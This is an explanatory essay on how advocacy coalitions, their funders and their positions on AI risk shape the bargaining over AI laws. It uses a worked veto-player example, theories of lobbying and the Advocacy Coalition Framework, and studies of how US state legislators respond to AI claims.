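# How advocacy coalitions and positions on AI risk shape policy bargaining

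## Who bargains over AI risk rules, and what does each side want?

Laws on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) result from bargaining. A legislator drafts a bill, companies and campaign groups press for changes, and the final text passes if enough legislators, and usually a governor or president, prefer it to no law. In the United States, most of this bargaining has taken place in the states because Congress has yet to agree on a general AI law. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

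The people who press legislators disagree about what the danger is and what to do about it. Some worry mainly about catastrophic risk: mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control through AI. Others worry about harms that people already report, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and injury to children. Critics of the safety movement and critics of the industry make much the same accusation, that a few well-organised groups on the other side, with few funders, can leave legislators less room to compromise. Testing that accusation requires knowing who the groups are, what they ask for and who pays them.

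An advocacy coalition is a set of people and organisations that share policy beliefs and coordinate to turn them into law. *Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Gabehart and Weible, 2023) summarises the theory of policymaking this idea comes from, in which officials can belong to coalitions alongside campaigners. A veto player is a person or body whose consent a law needs, such as a legislative chamber or a governor. A venture capital firm or a trade union, however rich or large, is not a veto player and has to work through one.

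### The rules on offer

Six policy tools, or types of rule, come up repeatedly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by computing power and revenue. The table lists the tools from least to most demanding.

| Tool | What the developer must do | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about its models or safety procedures | The developer |
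| Incident reporting | Tell a public body when something goes seriously wrong | The developer |
| Audits | Let an outsider check its models or procedures | The developer, usually |
| Liability | Pay for harm that its models cause | The developer, at its own expense if harm follows |
| Licensing | Obtain permission first | A regulator |
| Pause | Stop training or releasing certain models | Nobody, until the pause ends |

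The order is rough because liability rules require nothing in advance, but a strict version without a cap could cost a company more than a licence that a regulator grants routinely. Audits vary as much, depending on who conducts them and what happens after a bad result.

Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter. It determines which government's rules apply, so it does not belong on this ladder. A federal disclosure rule is a gain for people who want strict rules if it adds to state laws, but may be a loss if it replaces stronger ones. Floor preemption is a milder form that overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one.

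In early 2025, the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and the replies are a good record of who wants which policy tool. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed all 10,068. Google supported model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model, provided that it could keep its trade secrets. IBM wanted voluntary impact assessments instead of mandatory outside audits, while the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted bias audits with legal force. True Ventures, an investment firm, objected to making developers pay for harm that later arises from their models. Stricter regulation also has some less expected supporters. According to *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, some Trump officials wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", which would mean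 approval before sale.

### The coalitions and their money

AI safety advocates are groups whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk, whatever rules they favour. In *The Flood*, Leicht, who wants more of them, counts "only a handful" of advocacy organisations in Washington. The most prominent is Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit. Others include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and makes grants, and Encode, a smaller advocacy group. The fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, did much to turn such groups into a political force. According to Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption*, the safety movement drew in lawmakers and allies during that fight, and a mixed opposition formed and held together.

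Their funding comes from a few sources. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropy for AI safety and asked other donors to contribute. It argued, partly on political grounds, that right-of-centre groups benefit from having right-of-centre donors, that some conservative groups are a poor fit for Good Ventures, and that many grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source.

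The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for grantseekers and grantmakers, puts Coefficient Giving's safety grants in 2025 at $400 million, followed by Longview Philanthropy's at $60 million. Coefficient Giving's share is a little over 70% of the bulletin's total for that year, though many of the figures are best guesses and some money may appear twice. Coefficient Giving's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and training people for the field, up from $168 million in 2024, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Most of this money is not for advocacy, so the totals show that the field as a whole depends heavily on one funder, but not that the field's lobbying does.

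The evidence on who funds the advocacy groups is patchier. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and several individuals among its supporters, and says that it runs independently of its donors. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* records one grant to the group of $3 million over two years. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes a large, unconditional gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer, and InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* profile records revenue of $549.5 million that year, against less than $0.5 million the year before. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* names the Future of Life Institute and a fund of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as backers of Encode. That claim needs better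 support, because the article is a hostile piece in a student newspaper and gets the institute's leadership wrong. If a few donors were behind many groups, it would be easier for the groups to think alike, but this would not show that donors choose their positions.

Frontier developers pay for advocacy out of their own revenue, but they don't all want the same rules. In their 2025 comments, OpenAI, Google and Meta all asked for federal preemption, each warning about a tangle of state laws. Anthropic asked the government to require tests of powerful models for national-security dangers. It also broke with much of the industry in September 2025 by endorsing SB 53, California's frontier-AI bill. Later it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, so it is a regulated company that also funds advocates of more regulation. Transformer's *AI safety PACs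 should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Anthropic barred the use of this money to influence federal elections.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Its executives stepped up their calls for federal safety rules in 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI says the Brockmans gave as private citizens. Leading the Future also says it wants a national framework, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to, though such a framework might not be binding.

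Venture investors are the most consistent opponents of new rules. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, asked the government to punish actual misuse and not regulate speculative dangers. Carvão and colleagues write that investors and large companies both want federal law to preempt state AI laws, but for different reasons. Large companies want certainty at scale, while investors want startups to face low costs of entry. Major trade groups, such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Business Software Alliance, take positions closer to those of the large companies and favour a single set of voluntary standards. Free-market groups propose a limited form of preemption. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* describes a letter led by Americans for Prosperity that asks Congress to preempt only certain state laws, and only temporarily.

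Outside elections, much of the investors' side works through non-profits that don't have to name their donors. These include Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, and Innovation Council Action, which announced plans in April 2026 to spend $100 million against AI regulation. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's warnings about China. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, also speaks for the Digital First Project, which Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* traced to a non-profit with $505,000 from undisclosed donors in 2022. Public First Action, on the opposing side, has the same legal form and also keeps most of its donors private.

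Civil rights groups focus on the harm automated decisions have already done to people. The Leadership Conference's comment lists wrongful arrests, refused loans and lost jobs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants public comment before agencies buy AI systems, and looks favourably on state lawmaking. Carvão and colleagues found that industry comments rarely mentioned discrimination. Foundations have also put large sums behind this side. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces a joint fund about the size of Coefficient Giving's safety giving in 2025, though its purposes go well beyond lobbying. Fast Company Middle East says the groups the fund means to support include the AI Now Institute, which argues for public control over AI companies. Omidyar Network, one of ARI's supporters, takes part in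 the fund.

Unions put jobs first and fund most of their political work with members' dues. They have some contact with the AI safety movement. Longterm Wiki lists the AFL-CIO, a union federation, among the signatories of a declaration that the Future of Life Institute promoted in March 2026, but the site is machine-generated and so a weak source.

Child-safety groups want age checks, limits on chatbots and a legal duty on companies to protect minors. Many of the newer groups are conservative. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Alliance for a Better Future started in March 2026 with at least $10 million to spend. Others value these groups' endorsements because of their good reputation. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports complaints from organisers whom the Parents and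 Kids Safe AI Coalition had asked for endorsements. The organisers learned only afterwards that OpenAI had founded and paid for the coalition, and at least two organisations withdrew.

Open-source developers want the freedom to publish model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone run or alter it. Meta, IBM and Cloudflare all took this position in 2025, arguing that openness spreads American technology or lets more people find faults. They worry most about export controls on weights and any duty that assumes a developer can still control a model after release. Little of this coalition's funding comes from outside company budgets, and the same companies appear in other coalitions.

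### The split among conservatives

Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress through 2025 and 2026, so their disagreements affected whether a federal law could pass. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) describes four camps. Accelerationists want fast development under minimal rules. They include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, the White House's lead AI adviser until 2026. Populists around Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist, want to protect jobs. A pro-family camp puts children first, and a national-security camp, which includes Senator Josh Hawley, wants to keep American chips and AI technology from China.

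Tim Estes, whose company sells a safer internet for children, told Mitchell that the last three camps are allied and make up at least 80% of Donald Trump's base. He cited no poll for the number, but the quarrel is well documented. When Trump ordered a federal task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected in public. A few weeks earlier, Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had described that anger as common to both parties.

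The three allied camps do not want the same law either. Joe Allen, a populist writer, wants states to slow the companies down as much as they can. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute wants transparency and accountability, but not so much regulation that the United States loses to China. Both men can belong to an alliance against minimal rules until it has to decide how strict the rules should be.

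### How large the risk is, and which rule to have

Groups that agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about how the law should address them. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, offered a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI in exchange for preempting many state laws on AI development. Leicht and ARI both take catastrophic risk seriously, but Leicht liked the draft, while ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht argues that ARI and its allies expect a better offer later and cannot abandon partners who hate preemption. This is plausible, though it is an opponent's reading of their motives. Similarly, Meta and Anthropic both present China as the rival to beat, but Meta uses this to argue for exporting open models and Anthropic to argue for restricting the export of certain weights.

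Safety advocates, unions, child-safety groups and populists combined in 2025 to defeat a moratorium on state AI laws, though they didn't agree on what AI is likely to do. Leicht doubts that most of these partners would ever accept federal preemption of state laws in return for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. He may be right about that exchange, but some of them would accept preemption in return for other concessions. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project told Mitchell in April 2026 that pro-family groups like his would keep backing the White House's framework, including preemption, if it brought age verification and protection from chatbots.

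Polls can also blur whether voters want AI rules with which rules they want. Mitchell reports that more than 80% of likely voters in an OnMessage Strategies survey favoured government guardrails on AI. A legislator can learn from this that doing nothing is unpopular, but can learn very little about whether voters want disclosure or licensing.

### Two coalitions, or more?

Some accounts reduce the debate to two sides. Sexton, in *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, sets AI optimists against AI pessimists. Müller-Perron (2025) and a co-author make a more formal division in a conference paper that applies the Advocacy Coalition Framework to Joe Biden's presidency. They coded the beliefs, resources and strategies of "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal rules, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter ones. They conclude that the first coalition effectively moved US policy towards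 limited regulation.

The outcome fits what the innovation side wanted. *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Regulation During the Biden Administration* also describes a federal preference for voluntary measures and sector-by-sector oversight. The claim that lobbying caused this outcome is harder to accept on this evidence, because Congress was closely divided for most of those years and passes few large laws on any subject. Regulation would probably have been limited even if the innovation side had lobbied badly. Separating the two explanations would require cases where officials changed course after pressure.

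Carvão and colleagues sorted comments into six worldviews chosen in advance: accelerationists, responsible-AI advocates, open-AI innovators, safety advocates, public-interest groups and national-security hawks. A language model gave most comments two labels each. In a trial, its worldview labels matched a second model's about 85% of the time, so individual classifications are uncertain. Some organisations fell into several camps, a finding that does not depend on the labels. Anthropic, for instance, was both a safety advocate and a national-security hawk. The comments on preemption divided roughly into industry against civil society, but industry was split on open weights.

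The number of coalitions therefore depends on the question. A vote on one bill produces two sides, but there are more across several issues. This matters for bargaining because groups that care about different things can trade. Leamer told Mitchell that protections for children were the only way to win the child-safety coalition's support for preemption. On a single scale from weak rules to strict ones, that offer would appear as a small step towards strictness, and the exchange would be lost.

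## What sets the range of possible compromises?

A law can pass only if everyone whose consent it needs prefers it to the no-deal outcome, which is what happens if the bill fails. The bargaining range is the set of laws that meet this condition. The no-deal outcome is usually the existing law, but it can also be a replacement that people already expect, such as a court ruling or a ballot measure. Advocacy coalitions can change the range in several ways, which are easiest to tell apart with numbers.

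### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a state has no law on frontier AI, and possible laws range in stringency from 0 (no law) to 10. Two veto players must agree on any law. A legislative majority wants a law at 6, and the governor wants one at 3. Each loses one point for every unit between the law and its ideal.

If the bill fails, the majority loses 6 points and the governor loses 3. The governor therefore gains from any law less than 3 units away from 3, or between 0 and 6. The majority gains from anything above 0, so the bargaining range runs from 0 to 6.

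Now suppose an industry-funded group promises to campaign against the governor over any law above 2, and the governor would lose 2 points from that campaign. Before the threat, the governor would have signed a law at 5, because signing it meant losing 2 points and having no law meant losing 3. Signing it would now mean losing 4, so the governor would veto it. The governor would still sign a law at 3.5, which would mean losing 2.5 points. The governor's limit falls to 4, and the range shrinks to 0–4.

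Supporters of strict rules respond by threatening the majority over any law below 4. If the majority loses 3 points from this threat, it loses 7 in total with a law at 2 (4 for the distance and 3 for the threat), but only 6 with no law. The majority now refuses anything up to 3, and the range shrinks to 3–4. If it loses 4 points from the threat, the majority refuses everything below 4, while the governor gains nothing from a law at 4 or above. No compromise is then possible, though both the majority and the governor would have gained from a deal without the threat.

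The majority could then add something else that the governor wants, such as a job-training programme. If this is worth 1 point to the governor and leaves the majority no worse off, the governor's limit rises to just under 5. Laws from 4 to just under 5 can pass again.

In the last case, which is separate from the others, nobody applies pressure, but everyone expects voters to approve a strict ballot measure at 8 if the legislature does nothing. The majority would lose 2 points without a deal, so it accepts only laws between 4 and 8. The governor would lose 5 and accepts anything below 8, so the range of possible compromises is 4–8.

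| Situation | Majority accepts | Governor accepts | Bargaining range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | Above 0 | 0–6 | 0–6 | 6 |
| Governor loses 2 points for signing above 2 | Above 0 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 4 |
| Majority also loses 3 points for passing below 4 | Above 3 | 0–4 | 3–4 | 1 |
| Majority loses 4 points instead of 3 | 4 and above | 0–4 | None | 0 |
| Bill also includes an item worth 1 point to the governor | 4 and above | Below 5 | 4 to just under 5 | 1 |
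| No pressure, but a ballot measure expected at 8 | 4–8 | Below 8 | 4–8 | 4 |

Where the table shows a range with a dash, someone gains nothing at the exact end points.

Setting the threat against weak laws at 3 points helped the coalition that made it, because any law that passed would be stricter than 3. At 4 points, the threat left the coalition worse off because no law passed at all. Real coalitions can't see these numbers, so one could make a threat that seems reasonable and prevent a law it would have liked.

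The deadlock also depends on how much the majority loses if no law passes. In the example, supporters of strict rules punish the majority for passing a weak law but not for passing none. If they punished both by the same 4 points, the majority would lose 10 points with no law and would again accept anything above 0. The range would return to 0–4, even without the job-training programme. So pressure on a veto player rules out compromises only if it makes them worse for that player relative to having no law. A group that campaigns against legislators for voting for a weak bill, but forgives them when no bill passes, applies the kind of pressure that produces deadlock.

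### Width, location and the number of tools

In the example, the expected ballot measure changed both the width and the location of the range, which are easy to confuse. Width is the distance between the weakest and strictest laws that could pass, and location is where those laws sit on the scale. The width fell from 6 to 4, and the range moved towards stricter laws. An AI safety advocate might rightly call this progress, and a venture investor might just as rightly call it a loss of room to negotiate.

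A third factor is the number of policy tools under discussion, which a single scale of stringency can't show. Two bills could both score 4 on the scale, even if one combines incident reporting, light audits and some liability while the other has only a disclosure rule with heavy fines. If legislators stop considering the first kind of bill, the range on the scale might stay the same, but they have fewer tools to trade with. The job-training programme shows why this matters, because the parties ended the deadlock by adding something that was not on the scale.

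Narrowing means that the range gets smaller or that fewer tools remain under discussion. A shift towards weaker or stricter rules is not narrowing by itself. Narrowing is hard to observe in a real legislature, partly because negotiators have good reasons to hide the worst deal they would accept.

The range also does not determine which law passes. In the first row of the table, both sides prefer a law at 3 to any law below it, so a bargain should fall between 3 and 6. If the majority can send the governor a final bill to sign or veto, it can get a law just under 6. After the threat to the governor, it can get at most a law just under 4. A coalition can therefore weaken a law considerably without stopping it.

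### Who organises, and what reaches the table

The example began with two coalitions already applying pressure, but political scientists have long argued about which interests organise at all. The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who would all benefit from a policy may still do nothing to support it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they help. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake overcome this problem more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

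For AI bills, this predicts that frontier developers and their investors will out-organise the public. A company facing a new liability rule knows what the rule could cost it, while a citizen whom the rule would make slightly safer has little reason to pay for a lobbyist. In the worked example, the pressure would fall on the governor but not on the majority. The range would then narrow from the top, and the law would be weaker.

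Evidence on lobbying in general partly supports this. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008) examined a random sample of 98 issues on which groups lobbied the US federal government between 1999 and 2002. Citizens' groups made up about a quarter of the 1,244 organisations that played a major part, so widely shared interests were represented. But citizens' groups spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, while business corporations averaged more than $1 million.

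Olson's argument fits AI less well in its assumption that people pay for advocacy because they expect a return. Much of the money behind AI safety comes from a few wealthy donors who will gain no more from a safer world than anyone else. Philanthropy can give a widely shared interest the concentrated support that Olson expected only narrow interests to have. Regulated companies also differ in their interests, as Anthropic's gift to Public First Action showed.

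The advantage of concentrated interests may also depend on the issue. Mark Smith's research, discussed by Baumgartner and colleagues, found that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business group, was mostly unable to get what it wanted. Smith's explanation was that issues that unite all of business also tend to unite its opponents. If this holds for AI, companies should have more influence over a technical definition that few others notice than over whether to have a law.

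In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that a great deal of power lies in deciding which conflicts enter politics. He also argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on who gets drawn into it, so the losing side has a reason to bring in more people and the winning side to keep the conflict small.

Schattschneider's theory predicts that the range of options can narrow before any vote. Licensing might drop out of an AI debate without a recorded defeat because no legislator thinks it worth drafting. The theory also predicts that AI safety advocates who expect to lose will look for partners, as they did against the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. New partners bring their own demands, which could add policy tools to the discussion but make some trades harder because there are more people to satisfy.

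This theory is hard to confirm because a proposal can be missing for several reasons. Powerful groups may have kept licensing off the agenda, or few people may have wanted it. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that many issues never get raised, but they can't show which ones because they sampled only issues that lobbyists were already working on. AI proposals also have more ways onto an agenda than proposals on most other subjects. A group that keeps one out of Congress still has to keep it out of each state legislature.

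### What lobbyists do for legislators

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbying is usually not an attempt to buy votes or change minds, though people often picture it that way. Earlier research had found, puzzlingly, that lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them. The evidence for vote buying was also weak. One of the most careful studies the paper cites found that farm groups had raised their contributions by only $180 during the debate on a 1985 farm bill and by $130 during the next one in 1990, which would be very little to pay for votes.

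Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators care about many issues but have too little time and staff to work on them all. Lobbyists specialise in a few. They can give a friendly legislator policy analysis, a draft speech or a count of likely votes, and the legislator can then do more for a cause they both support.

Their model treats the legislator as having a fixed budget of effort to divide between the lobbyist's issue and everything else. Some help works like a simple grant. If a lobbyist supplies a speech the legislator had already planned to give, the legislator saves time and may spend most of it on other issues. More often, the help works like a matching grant, because the legislator's office has to do some work of its own to use it. For example, an assistant might have to drop another task to develop the lobbyist's amendment. This draws effort towards the lobbyist's issue and possibly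 away from others. In both cases, the help changes the legislator's budget but not their preferences.

In the worked example, this kind of lobbying would leave the ideals at 6 and 3 and the range at 0–6, but it would affect which laws within that range were drafted. For AI bills, Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that safety advocates will mostly help legislators who already worry about AI, that companies will mostly help those who already dislike regulation, and that groups with more staff will get more of their preferred tools into bill text. These groups might also widen the set of tools, since someone has to invent each trade. But if only one side can afford that work, a legislature could end up discussing few tools even though no member changed position or acted corruptly.

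Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion when the legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely to settle the matter, and the result is in doubt. A close floor vote on an AI bill would meet all three conditions.

Interest groups can also lobby from outside, by stirring up a legislator's constituents. The effect depends on the legislator's position. A supporter works harder for the bill, and someone near the middle may switch sides. A firm opponent may still vote no but put less effort into blocking the bill, to be harder to blame. A researcher who looked only at votes would miss these changes in effort.

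Two of the theory's assumptions look doubtful for AI. Hall and Deardorff write that most legislators have firm positions on most issues, which is plausible for farm subsidies or taxes. AI is a newer issue, and more legislators may be undecided, so persuasion could matter more. They also assume that legislators can usually tell what a lobbyist wants, partly because lying ruins a lobbyist's reputation. OpenAI's hidden role in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition shows that a group's backers are not always visible.

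The theory is also less precise when allies share a goal but disagree on the means, which Hall and Deardorff identify as a gap to fill. This gap applies to a legislator who wants to protect children from chatbots and takes help from a group mainly concerned about catastrophic risk.

### The advantage of existing law

Most lobbying campaigns to change federal policy fail. In the sample Baumgartner and colleagues studied, policy stayed the same on almost seven issues in ten after two years and on about six in ten after four. Over the four years, significant changes were more than twice as common as modest ones.

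Money explained less about which side won than many people would expect. The side with more of a particular resource won an issue between 45% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance. In their published book, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) attribute less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts to resources. They explain this partly by competition, because when one side mobilises, the other tends to follow. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance between the sides.

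Another part of the explanation is that rich and poor groups often work together. When telephone companies tried to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone service, they paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to be its public face. The groups that joined agreed that the tax hurt the people they represented. The campaign still failed. So a coalition of unlike members is weak evidence that the richer members bought the poorer ones' support, and it doesn't guarantee success.

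Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources mattered somewhat when they compared each side with its opponents and controlled for other influences. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in relative resources raised the predicted chance that defenders of existing policy would succeed over two years from 76% to 94%. For groups that wanted change, the same increase raised the chance of at least a modest change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders, and there was no significant relationship for challengers.

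The White House mattered more. When the administration supported a change, the predicted chance that existing policy would survive for two years fell from 88% to 29%. Part of that drop could reflect which issues presidents choose, since they may prefer to back changes they expect to succeed.

If these results hold for AI, most bills will fail, money will be more effective at blocking laws than at passing them, and the position of the president or governor will matter a great deal. Because most proposals on other subjects fail too, the failure of an AI bill is weak evidence that advocacy narrowed the range of possible compromises.

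The bargaining example suggests one reason why existing law has this advantage. Suppose the state already had a law at 4. The governor, who wants 3, would accept only a weaker law, and the majority, who want 6, would accept only a stricter one, so the range of possible compromises would be empty even without outside pressure. The same is true whenever a law lies between the positions that two veto players prefer, because any change would make at least one of them worse off. By this reasoning, a state's first AI law should be easier to pass than a major revision of it.

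AI policy may differ from the issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied. They found that most lobbying concerns programmes with a long history, in which the existing policy already reflects earlier fights. Almost no law dealt specifically with frontier AI when the bargaining began, and both sides could gain from having some. The no-deal outcome is also less stable than it was for most of the issues in their study. A company that blocks a federal law may face stricter state laws the following year, and a legislature that does nothing may face a ballot measure. Their data cover only the federal government and predate super PACs, so they may not describe state legislatures or current elections well.

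### Beliefs that are hard to trade

The theories discussed so far assume that participants know what they want. The Advocacy Coalition Framework explains where those aims come from and why they change slowly. In a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier and Weible (2007) sort beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs concern basic values, such as how to weigh liberty against equality or government against markets, and people mostly acquire them in childhood. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a field of policy, including how serious its problems are and who should have authority over them. Secondary beliefs concern details such as the rules and budget of one programme. Broader beliefs are much harder to change than narrower ones.

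People who disagree about core beliefs can still agree on details. Around Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, one side wanted to develop the land and the other to preserve it, but Sabatier suggests that both might accept limits on building where steep slopes made erosion severe. Similarly, two coalitions that disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control could still agree on a deadline for reporting incidents. Licensing and pauses would be harder to agree on, because they raise the question of who should decide whether a model is safe enough to exist. The framework therefore predicts that bargaining will favour policies that both sides can treat as details.

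AI coalitions don't always follow this pattern. The alliance against the 2025 moratorium coordinated without shared beliefs about AI. More recent research on the framework allows for this. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 works and concludes that trust and access to resources affect whether groups coordinate, as do shared beliefs. Sabatier also distinguishes mature policy fields, where specialists have argued for many years, from new ones. AI policy is closer to a new field, so positions in it may be less settled than in the framework's usual cases.

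The framework also predicts mistrust. *The Devil Shift* (Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin, 1987) introduced the "devil shift", the tendency to see opponents as more hostile and more powerful than they are. Sabatier's explanation is that people interpret new information through what they already believe, and remember their defeats because they feel losses more strongly than gains. Politicians seem to do this too. *Politicians' distorted perceptions* (2016), a summary from the Swiss research institute Eawag, reports that they overestimate both their opponents' influence and how far their opponents' positions are from their own.

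Such mistakes could stop a law even when the range is wide. Suppose the governor in the example wants a law at 3, but the majority believes the governor wants none. The majority would expect a veto of any bill and might never send one, although every law between 0 and 6 would have made both of them better off. A governor who overestimates an industry group could also give way to a threat that the group can't carry out, which would narrow the range in practice.

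A coalition's low opinion of its opponents is sometimes accurate. Some groups on both sides of the AI debate have a great deal of money, and some want what their critics say they want. To show a devil shift, researchers would have to compare what each coalition believes about the other with what the other actually wants and can do.

Brokers can help with this problem. In the framework, a broker stands between the coalitions and looks for a settlement both can accept. For an AI bill, this might be a committee chair who can find out privately what each side would accept. A trusted broker should make deals more likely without changing anyone's ideal law. This depends on both coalitions seeing the same person as neutral, which is harder if each believes the other controls the process.

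The framework's best-known prediction, in its earlier form, was that major policy change required a shock from outside the field, such as a change in the economy, in who governs or in another field's policies. Nohrstedt, in *Advancing Comparative Policy Process Research*, notes that theories of policy change generally make a similar assumption. For AI, this would mean that years of lobbying produce only small changes until an election or a disaster changes the veto players or the no-deal outcome. But a disaster might not bring the coalitions together. If they interpret new information through their existing beliefs, each could take the same accident as proof that it had been right.

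In 2007, Sabatier added shocks within the field itself and negotiated agreements between coalitions as two more routes to major change. This makes the framework more realistic but harder to test, because almost any major law could now fit one of the routes. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, calls the framework largely descriptive and argues that most of its hypotheses are fairly trivial, with little evidence to confirm them. After a major AI law passes, someone could almost always find an event that came before it. The prediction would be more informative if researchers said beforehand which events should lead to a law, then counted the similar events that did not.

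## How do legislators respond to different claims about AI risk?

A claim about AI risk might lead a legislator to read more about AI, to support regulation in general, to favour a particular policy tool or to vote for a bill. Most studies measure only one or two of these responses. The main experiment on state legislators took place in late 2021, and the main survey of them began that December. Both predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they show how legislators responded when political debate about AI was mostly about uses such as facial recognition, hiring software and self-driving cars.

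### What gets a legislator's attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether stories about AI interest legislators as much as facts do. Working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed webinar invitations to nearly every state legislative office (more than 7,300). They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only gave background on the think tank. Each type had one version about technological competition and another about ethics. The competition story described growing competition between the United States and China, and the ethics story described the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

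Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to learn more, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, which they treat as equally effective. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition, and they report that this was true in both parties.

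Because the assignment was random, the content of the emails very probably caused the difference. But the percentages are relative, so if 3% of offices had engaged with the control emails, a 34% increase would bring that to only about 4%.

Engagement is also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. Clicking a link takes a few seconds, and an assistant may do it. A legislator who opposes regulation might click to see what the other side is arguing. In the terms of the worked example, a legislator could spend more time on AI and still want a law at the same point on the scale, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict.

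The ethics emails dealt with present harms, and neither version of the emails was about catastrophic risk. AI safety advocates therefore can't tell from the result whether a warning about loss of human control would interest legislators as much. Researchers have tested such warnings on the general public, but legislators also hear from staff and lobbyists and may react differently.

Offices in more professional legislatures, which have more staff, longer sessions and higher pay, engaged more with both stories and expert information. Schiff and Schiff see this as a dilemma because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most. Offices in states with little experience with AI policy also engaged more. If they clicked because AI was new to them, the same emails might get less attention today, when many more groups compete to explain AI to legislators.

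Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked instead at what members of Congress discussed. He compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from Congress. When the public tweeted more about AI, Congress tended to do the same afterward. This pattern also held for tweets about AI and the economy, but not for tweets about AI and ethics. The result differs from that of the email experiment, in which ethics did just as well. One possible reason is that legislators take a public position when they tweet, but not when they open an email. Schiff also cautions that his method provides only limited evidence about causes.

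### Agreement on the problem, disagreement on the tool

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed 7,355 state legislators to ask what they thought about AI and what they wanted to do about it. Replies came from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Of these, 96% said that AI needs careful management, 65% wanted to start regulating it immediately, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) gave similar answers about those risks.

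The parties differed more over what government should do. About two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred governments to monitor companies and offer incentives, and 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise. But support for some tools did not clearly differ by party. For example, 45% of all respondents would require companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

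Opinions also depended on what AI was used for. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought so. The parties were close on self-driving cars and online recommendations, probably because neither had a settled position on them.

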